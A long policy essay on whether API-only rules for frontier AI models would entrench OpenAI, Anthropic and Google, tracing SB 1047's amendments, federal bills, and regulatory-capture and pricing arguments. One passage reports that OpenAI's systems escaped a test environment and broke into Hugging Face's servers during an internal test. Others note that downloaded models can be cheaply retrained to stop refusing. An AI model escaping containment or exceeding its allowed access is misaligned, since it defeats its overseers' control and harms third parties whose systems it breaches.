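# Whether API-only mandates entrench incumbent frontier AI developers

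## What an API-only mandate is and how it could protect incumbents

An API-only mandate is a legal rule that lets developers offer the most capable AI models only as a hosted service and forbids them to release the files others would need to run those models. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers and receives its answers. Supporters want such a rule for safety, because a developer that keeps a model on its own machines can monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. One objection is that the rule would protect the companies already in the lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the market for frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time, and all three already sell their best models as hosted services. Requiring everyone else to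 do the same might entrench them, meaning that rivals would be lastingly less able to win customers than they would have been without the rule.

Few proposals explicitly require API-only access. More often, a bill imposes a licensing requirement, test or duty that hosted models can meet but released models cannot, which makes it a de facto API-only mandate.

### What changes hands when a developer releases weights

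Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that encode everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. In a draft AI statute, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, lists four "distribution modes": open-weights release, open-source release (weights, code and training data together), hosted inference through an API or user interface, and on-device distribution. An API-only mandate would allow hosted inference and prohibit both kinds of open release. On-device distribution is a borderline case because the weights are stored on the customer's phone or laptop, where a skilled owner may be able to extract them.

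Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can filter, log or refuse it, or close the customer's account. A developer permanently gives up these powers when it publishes the model's weights, because it then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A hospital that downloads the weights can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, can fine-tune it (train it further on its own data), and need not worry that the supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product.

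The money moves differently too.

| | Hosted model, weights withheld | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Charges by use or subscription, and sets the price | Earns nothing from the download; may sell its own hosted version, support or commercial licences |
| Cloud host | Rents servers to the developer, or resells access on agreed terms | Can serve the model in competition with other hosts, where the licence allows |
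| Fine-tuner | Depends on whatever customisation the developer offers | Can alter the weights and sell or share the result |
| Application builder | Pays the developer's price | Picks the cheapest host, or runs the model itself |

When several hosts sell the same open model, competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running it. A mandate would remove that competition as well as a rival developer's product. It would also affect people who build on released weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary against such restrictions, counts over 38,000 shared derivatives of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Those figures measure experimentation better than revenue, and a rule confined to frontier models would leave most of these derivatives untouched. Still, application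 builders have money at stake. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, told lawmakers in December 2026 that open weights lower AI costs across industries.

A company might give away a model that was expensive to build in the hope of earning more from its other businesses. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the economics of AI policy, Stout (2026) compares open models to Linux, the free operating system under Android and much of cloud computing. Value moved from the operating system to distribution, applications and integration, and companies that sold those things profited from building on free software.

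### Rules that would keep weights on the server

The simplest design is an outright ban on releasing the weights of models above some level of capability. It restricts developers that want to publish weights, and perhaps the platforms that store the files. A company that offers its models only through an API would not have to change anything.

A licensing requirement is the next most severe option. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, bipartisan proposals in Congress have repeatedly sought to allow only "frontier models with low risk [to] be licensed for open-source deployment". The commentary doesn't link the phrase to a particular bill, and it interprets such proposals as making it a crime to upload or even download open models. Two Senate bills that expressly cover open release would restrict it less directly.

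In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created a Commerce Department office to review models before deployment. The review would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. The bill's definition of deployment included "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model". AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, summarises the bill as prohibiting the deployment of risky models and lists it as defunct. The sponsors anticipated the competition problem, writing in a non-binding statement of Congress's opinion that new requirements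 should not "bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery".

The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under it, "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" unless that person takes part in a federal testing programme and hands over code, training data and weights on request. Here too deployment includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The coverage threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would test the model and write a report, and the developer could then publish the weights. Because the bill sets no passing mark, it does not amount to a licence. But within 360 days the department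 would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements.

Both bills also count some downstream companies as developers. Romney's bill includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, and Hawley's includes anyone who substantially modifies one. A small firm that downloaded and retrained a very large open model could therefore have had the same duties as the lab that built it.

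A neutral-looking rule can turn into an API-only mandate when it requires models to pass a test. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an attacker can get dangerous help from a model. A hosted model is tested with filters, account checks and monitoring in place. An open model is tested without those protections, against an attacker who can retrain it until it stops refusing, which even AI Frontiers concedes is sometimes trivially easy. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) deliberately accepts something like this outcome, since it recommends opening a model only when credible evidence shows that its developer can effectively mitigate the risks.

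Bills that would grant this kind of power reached Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would set government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would apply to both closed and open developers. How much either would restrict open-weight models depends on whether evaluators assess the model alone or with its safeguards.

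A duty to be able to shut a model down separates the two kinds of developer more sharply, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies from thousands of private disks. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included such a duty. A House bill of July 2026 would instead authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). For an open model, officials would have to send that order to every company running a copy. The incident that prompted the bill involved closed models. During an internal test, OpenAI's systems escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main library of open models.

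A ban on foreign open weights would restrict Americans first, because the US government can reach the American firms that host or use Chinese models but not the Chinese laboratories that make them. The idea gained support in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the White House accused it of distillation, or training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions and of the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Stout doubts that these tools could stop a download. The Entity List limits what Americans may send to Moonshot, not what they copy from it. Export rules generally exempt published software, and the emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, a provision courts used in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Procurement bans and orders against services have a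 stronger legal basis. A workable foreign ban would therefore fall mainly on cloud hosts and government contractors, and it would help American open-weight developers as well as closed ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder approach, a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Some proposals go further than any of these without being API-only mandates. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a federal permit to work on advanced AI at all, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The permit requirement might well keep newcomers out, but it does not distinguish between hosting a model and releasing it.

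### The law in December 2026

No API-only mandate is in force in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, but these concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Federal licensing exists only in bills, and a licensing statute would probably face lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study that favours restricting the release of dangerous models, examines the risk of challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

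The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* says the order "stops short of imposing licensing requirements", mandatory safety testing or a government veto, and that developers keep control over when they release. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews and dropped them. Hawley responded to the order by asking Congress to make reviews compulsory.

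Practice soon became stricter than the text. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and broad release followed only after what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that government approval for public release had become a formal practice. In August, five Democratic senators sent a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The White House has nonetheless kept to voluntary measures. In late September, technology executives signed a framework for self-regulation (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). None of this forbids anyone to publish weights, but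 a company that wants good relations with Washington may hesitate to do so, because an informal request to wait only works before publication.

### How a safety rule can protect an incumbent

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and get it shaped for their own benefit. The state can offer them things they cannot secure alone, such as barriers to entry and the suppression of substitutes. Stigler's example was butter producers who want to hold back margarine. An open model that does most of what a hosted one does, for less, is a comparable substitute. A few firms each gain a lot from such a rule and so organise to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight it. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve an industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense.

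Stigler's account leaves out the people who want a rule for its stated purpose. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added them in 1983 with the story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Laws that close liquor shops on Sundays please Baptists, who object to drinking, and bootleggers, who can then sell on Sundays without competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups don't ever have to meet. In the argument over open weights, critics cast safety advocates as the Baptists and closed developers as the bootleggers, though one company can be both. Whether closed developers would profit from a mandate is a separate question from whether the safety arguments for it are correct.

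*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to an incumbent's cost of serving a given amount of text and $4 to its rivals' cost, and the market price rises by $3 as a result. The incumbent then earns $2 more on each unit and comes out ahead unless it loses too many sales at the higher price. Under an API-only mandate, a company that already hosts all its models would pay almost nothing to comply. A rival that releases its weights could still sell its model as a service, but would lose the outside hosts and fine-tuners who spread it for free. A rival with its own data centres and sales staff could absorb that loss far more easily than a laboratory that relied on others to run its models.

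Arguments about regulatory capture tend to merge three claims that need different evidence: that incumbents want the rule, that they shaped it, and that it reduces competition. Stout moves from the third claim to the second within a sentence, writing that a ban would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat" and that such protection invites regulatory capture. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing, which is evidence of what they want and of an attempt to influence the process, but does not show that they got what they asked for. Public statements and commercial interests can indicate what incumbents want, but only the record of meetings, drafts and amendments can establish that they shaped a rule. Even that would not establish its effect on competition, because legislators can entrench incumbents without being lobbied, and a rule that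 incumbents wrote can change very little.

Effect is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what developers would have done without the rule. Some were already holding back their best models. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it trailed the company's own GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model and hinted that future ones might stay closed. If no American company would publish a frontier model anyway, a ban on release would take little away from customers. However, even sceptics rated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about level with the best public models of early 2026, and an American ban would do little to stop Moonshot publishing. Unless Congress also kept American hosts from serving foreign weights, the incumbents would still face foreign open-weight competition, and the ban would shut out only their American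 open-weight rivals.

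## The dispute over California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to switch them off, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It never mentioned APIs and did not ban publishing model weights. Venture capitalists, software foundations and members of Congress nevertheless attacked it over the next seven months as a threat to large open models, and several added that it would strengthen companies that keep their models closed. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly in response, so some of the criticism that was fair when made was out of date by the final vote.

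### The bill as introduced

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any model likely to perform about as well. Because it set no minimum cost, it would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. The bill listed mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, conduct by the model itself that did as much damage and would be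 a crime if a human did it, and anything of comparable severity. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the duties. Other developers had to secure the weights against theft, write a safety protocol, certify compliance every year and build in "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

The definition of that shutdown created the first problem for open models. It meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A derivative model was any copy, modified or not, and a person was any individual or organisation. Before release, the developer also had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm (one of the listed disasters). If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.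 The tests had to account for any capabilities that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning.

A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still meet these duties if it kept the model behind an API. If it published the weights, it could not shut down downloaded copies or stop other people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

Fine-tuning a model takes very little data compared with training it. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, committee staff cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for the training of GPT-4. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as much text. Yet the bill expected the original developer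 to guard against what the altered copy might do. The only sure way to comply was to withhold the weights, which would have made the bill a de facto API-only mandate even though it banned nothing by name.

Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, based on interviews with supporters and opponents, reached a similar conclusion by considering how companies respond to legal risk. When a law has several possible readings and some carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer tells the client to assume the worst one. For Meta, that would have meant publishing no models above the threshold.

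The argument was incomplete, because a developer that made the positive safety determination could publish its weights freely. The California Chamber of Commerce called this option a catch-22, arguing that the developer had to judge the model before training it, when there was no model to test. This objection was overstated, because the bill also let a developer train the model under the full set of duties, test it, and make the determination then.

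### What the amendments changed

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. That month Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, invited further amendments and promised a town hall meeting. The shutdown duty was then rewritten three times.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Did this include downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Yes, on a literal reading |
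| 5 June | Copies held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences | Mostly not |
| 18 June (committee) | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Disputed |
| Final text, August | Models and derivatives the developer controlled | No |

The California Legislature's text of 5 June exempted copies held under a licence that the licensor did not grant case by case or negotiate separately. Ordinary open licences qualify because they are offered to everyone on the same terms. The same amendments limited covered models to those whose computing power cost more than $100 million, and dropped the clause about models of similar performance.

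Two weeks later the Assembly's privacy committee simplified the definition of a full shutdown. It now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Committee staff wrote that the open source community could "rest easy", since downloaded models would contain no immutable kill switch.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, disagreed in a letter to Wiener of 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It argued that the words about control limited only the derivatives, so the duty to shut down a covered model still applied wherever that model was running. The grammar allowed this reading, but the committee's definitions also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty would not cover a downloaded copy. The final text settled the matter by applying the same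 limit to covered models, with the wording "a covered model controlled by a developer".

On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the phrase "kill switch" misleading and wrote that the bill had never required developers to keep the ability to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. That claim is hard to reconcile with the February wording, which referred to "all copies" in the possession of "a person". The critics had found a real defect, which the amendments removed.

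The final text kept a smaller shutdown duty for cloud companies. The operator of a large computing cluster had to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or operate models, if that customer was renting enough capacity to train a covered model. A big company running downloaded weights could therefore still have lost its service if it ran them in a rented data centre, but not if it ran them on its own machines.

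The last large set of changes came on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. Several bore directly on open weights:

- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure.
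- Developers had to take "reasonable care" against critical harms. The earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance" that they would not occur.
- The state could fine a developer only for a violation that caused actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- The original developer would answer for a modified model only if its own work had caused or materially enabled the harm.

The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges from compliance statements and abolished a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

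One deleted provision concerned competition more than safety. In the bill since February, it required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and forbade "noncompetitive activity in determining price or access". It would have applied to the same companies that critics expected the bill to favour. Calvin attributed its removal to feedback from startups and larger companies about unintended consequences.

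### The objections and Wiener's replies

Much of the opposition concerned the bill's vagueness. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, which was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Sherman objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". In both phrases, Meta was saying that it could not comply, not that its rivals would profit.

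Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expanded on the point about standards in a letter to Wiener on 7 August. Lofgren (2024) argued that developers did not yet have a standardised evaluation to confirm that a system was capable of a critical harm, and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting discrimination and misinformation. A week later, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the argument to the speaker of the Assembly.

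Wiener answered that the large laboratories had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing, so the bill only turned a voluntary commitment into law. Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that innovation and safety were complementary goals, and disputed several of her claims. The change to "reasonable care" four days later was a more substantial reply, because courts routinely apply that standard in negligence cases. But they had not applied it to published weights, and the remaining uncertainty would have burdened open developers more, because a company that misjudges the standard can add a filter to a hosted model the next day but can't take back released weights.

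Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for audits and certifications, while startups must pay outside counsel. Wiener replied that startups were exempt, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm called that threshold largely meaningless and noted that many AI startups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. But a company can raise that sum without spending it on computing power for a single model.

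Andreessen Horowitz's other evidence was weaker. The firm counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, and predicted that many startups would soon cross it. But those totals were for training the models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to computing power spent on fine-tuning a model already covered. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, although by then the bill's definition of a developer excluded people who made small modifications. The August amendments put a dollar figure on that exclusion.

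The claim that the bill would concentrate the market had a stronger basis. Lofgren explained the mechanism most clearly: small companies have advanced models to work with because larger companies release them, and larger companies will stop if they are liable for what strangers do with those models. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, predicted that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote jointly with Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI to ask for a proportionate division of responsibility. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla warned in a separate statement that AI was becoming "closed and consolidated in the hands of a few large, tech companies" and that SB 1047 would further the trend.

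Lofgren's remarks about kill switches described the bill less accurately. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system if the developer "could pull the plug at any time". By August, the bill's shutdown requirement for developers posed little threat to people who used downloaded weights. Her description fairly describes the position of API customers, whose access a developer can cut off with or without SB 1047.

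The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was the critic that explicitly raised entrenchment, telling the Assembly committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by giving special treatment to their models and to models built on them. At that stage the bill exempted derivative models from most duties, so building on an existing model was legally easier than training a new one. The exemption, which the committee removed, would have favored whichever models people could copy and modify. In 2024 those were mainly open models, so it would have helped Meta's Llama at least as much as any closed model.

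All of these are predictions about the bill's effect on competition, which is separate from regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz came closest to alleging capture when it wrote that compliance costs would handicap startups and open source projects "to the benefit of big tech", but its letter did not accuse big tech of writing the bill. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Google, one of the companies that a rule against open weights would supposedly protect, opposed it. The recorded amendments were mostly changes that the bill's critics had asked for.

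### What the final text would have required of an open-weight developer

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version of the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August. Until 2027, the bill defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation counts, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

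No open-weight model available in the summer of 2024 met that test. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so Meta could have used more than two and a half times as much computation before the bill applied. Mistral's small models and the thousands of Llama derivatives fell far below it. The practical question was whether Meta, or another developer with a comparable budget, would release the next generation of open-weight models.

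Understanding AI described two scenarios in which the question of entrenchment might never arise. Computing power was getting cheaper, so companies might keep building frontier models for under $100 million, and the bill would not cover them. Or costs might rise so high that nobody could afford to give a model away. Between those extremes, the article predicted a market with "a proprietary tier of higher-performing models" and a much weaker open tier, which is roughly what the critics meant by entrenchment.

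A developer that did cross the threshold would have had to do most of the same things whether it meant to publish the weights or not:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the shutdown capability for copies it controlled, and write and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards.
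3. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

An open-weight developer could have done nearly all of this. Its annual duties might have lasted longer than those for a hosted model, because the statement was due as long as the model remained in public use, and a developer that has published its weights does not control when public use ends.

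SB 1047 could have stopped a release through its ban on making a model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban's wording treated open and closed models alike, but the testing procedure had to take "safeguards into account as appropriate" and address what people might do to the model after training. Together, these requirements would have let developers rely on safeguards for a hosted model that users might remove from an open one. This difference would not have mattered for a model with no dangerous abilities. But if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the bill could have allowed its developer to offer it through an API while prohibiting the developer from releasing it for download.

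Two other clauses also favoured closed developers over open ones. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Most of those developers sold hosted access, so open developers would have been judged partly against the practices of closed companies. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a developer could not have used a licence to make downloaders responsible.

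Other clauses helped open developers. The definition of critical harm excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, says judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the damage anyway. A developer could have argued that its release added little if an equally capable open model was already available. The first company to publish weights at a new level of capability would not have had this defence, and that company is also the most likely to take customers from the closed leaders.

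Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explained that the original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing power. The bill's final definition of a derivative, however, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under a literal reading, a $1,000 fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might well have disregarded the literal wording. Even the literal wording probably would not have freed the developer of responsibility, because the required tests had to consider later modifications of every kind.

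The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a later one. If the compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, and order a developer to change what it was doing. Since a critical harm could mean $500 million in losses, the damages would have worried a company like Meta more than the fines. Wiener observed that anyone injured could already sue developers for negligence, whereas only the Attorney General could sue for most violations of SB 1047. That is a fair point about how many people could sue, but it does not address the concern about the ban on release, which was new.

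Wiener's denial that the bill would "effectively ban open source releases" was therefore right about every open model of 2024 and any later one that proved safe. But for a very large model with dangerous abilities, the bill would have worked as an API-only mandate, as its critics said. Mowshowitz accepted this and told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped such a release, the release ought to have been stopped. How many releases the bill would have blocked depended on how dangerous the next generation of models turned out to be, which nobody knew in 2024.

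### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. The message did not mention open weights or competition among developers. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren likewise called for a framework based on empirical data, and said the federal government should write it.

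Newsom's main objection, that SB 1047 selected models by cost rather than danger, conflicted with what the open-weight camp wanted. A law based on danger, regardless of cost, could have covered many more open models than SB 1047 did, including ones from small developers. California's next attempt, SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, still has a compute threshold but contains no shutdown duty.

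## The argument that API-only mandates entrench incumbents

In 2024, critics of SB 1047 were mostly arguing about open models that nobody had built yet. By July 2026 they could point to Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due out on 27 July. On 24 July a broad coalition of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google soon joined the coalition, but Anthropic did not.

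Together, the letter and the essays that appeared around it supply a five-step argument:

1. Open weights are the main low-cost substitute for closed models.
2. A mandate removes that substitute at the top of the market, where it limits what the leading companies can charge.
3. A mandate also closes off a cheap way for new developers to win users.
4. Customers become dependent on their supplier, because they can no longer keep, adapt or freeze the model they rely on.
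5. Incumbents supply the expertise that governments use to write thresholds and tests, so the rules tend to suit them.

All five claims are empirical, and the first four do not depend on the fifth. Much of the writing from 2026 opposes a ban on Chinese models. An API-only mandate would go further, because it would also stop American developers from publishing weights.

### What a substitute does to prices

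The letter's signatories first argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion. The estimate shows the size of the price gap but not whether buyers thought the cheaper models were good enough. Since most of those savings went unrealized, many buyers probably either thought the cheaper models weren't good enough or found switching costly.

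The signatories themselves recommend keeping frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models everywhere else. If customers followed that advice, open and closed models would largely be used for different tasks, and a mandate confined to frontier models would not affect the cheap everyday ones. The second step of the argument holds only if open models also compete for the difficult work.

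Kimi K3 is the best candidate so far. It outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that, despite its lower price per token, K3 had no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for how many tokens it uses and how fast it produces them.

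Even a good substitute lowers prices only if nothing else already keeps them as low. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $10 for a piece of work by the best closed model. An open model's version is worth $7 to the firm and costs $2 to produce, which leaves the firm $5 ahead, so it will pay no more than $5 for the closed model. If a mandate removes that open model and leaves an older one, whose work is worth $4 and costs $1, the firm would come out only $3 ahead with the older model, and the closed developer can charge up to $7. But if a second closed developer sells equally good work for $4, the firm pays $4 with or without the mandate.

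The second step therefore fails if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already push one another's prices below the level that open models would impose. It would also be weakened if their prices did not fall when strong open models appeared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts at least the direction of the effect. In a July 2026 company post, he wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open weights "would protect US AI companies from competition", which he said had never been his goal.

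A fixed threshold would also do more damage each year, because closed models would keep improving while open ones stayed at about the same level. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted on 12 July that the government would soon ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lambert argues that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, so cutting off new Chinese releases would "demolish" the American businesses that host and fine-tune them. The harm would be smaller if lawmakers raised the threshold as the frontier advanced, because open models would then trail by a roughly constant distance.

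### How challengers get in

A new laboratory that may offer only an API has to pay for servers before it has many customers and persuade companies to send their data to a firm they barely know. If it publishes its weights, cloud companies can pay to run the model and developers can try it without signing a contract. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks Chinese laboratories publish their weights for this reason. His article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that a challenger draws developers away from the American leaders by offering a more open product. If enough developers build on Kimi or Qwen, he expects those models to become the foundation of later software, as Linux did for the internet.

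Published weights also help companies that have never trained a large model from scratch. David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave two examples on the All-In podcast (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He said the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines both started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, he later claimed that Harvey, a legal software startup, trained Kimi K3 on legal data and got top-tier results on legal benchmarks at a fraction of the cost of closed models.

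Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark goes further in an op-ed quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), writing that nearly everyone in the AI economy except Anthropic and OpenAI has reason to prefer an open foundation. Gurley and Sacks are both investors, and cheap models benefit the application companies that investors fund. They therefore have a financial motive to make this argument, but readers can check the examples independently.

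The weak point in this step is that gaining users doesn't necessarily bring in revenue. Open-weight companies sell hosting, customisation and agents, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that their investment and valuations remain far below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can also enter the market without publishing weights. Anthropic became one of the three leaders without ever releasing an open-weight model.

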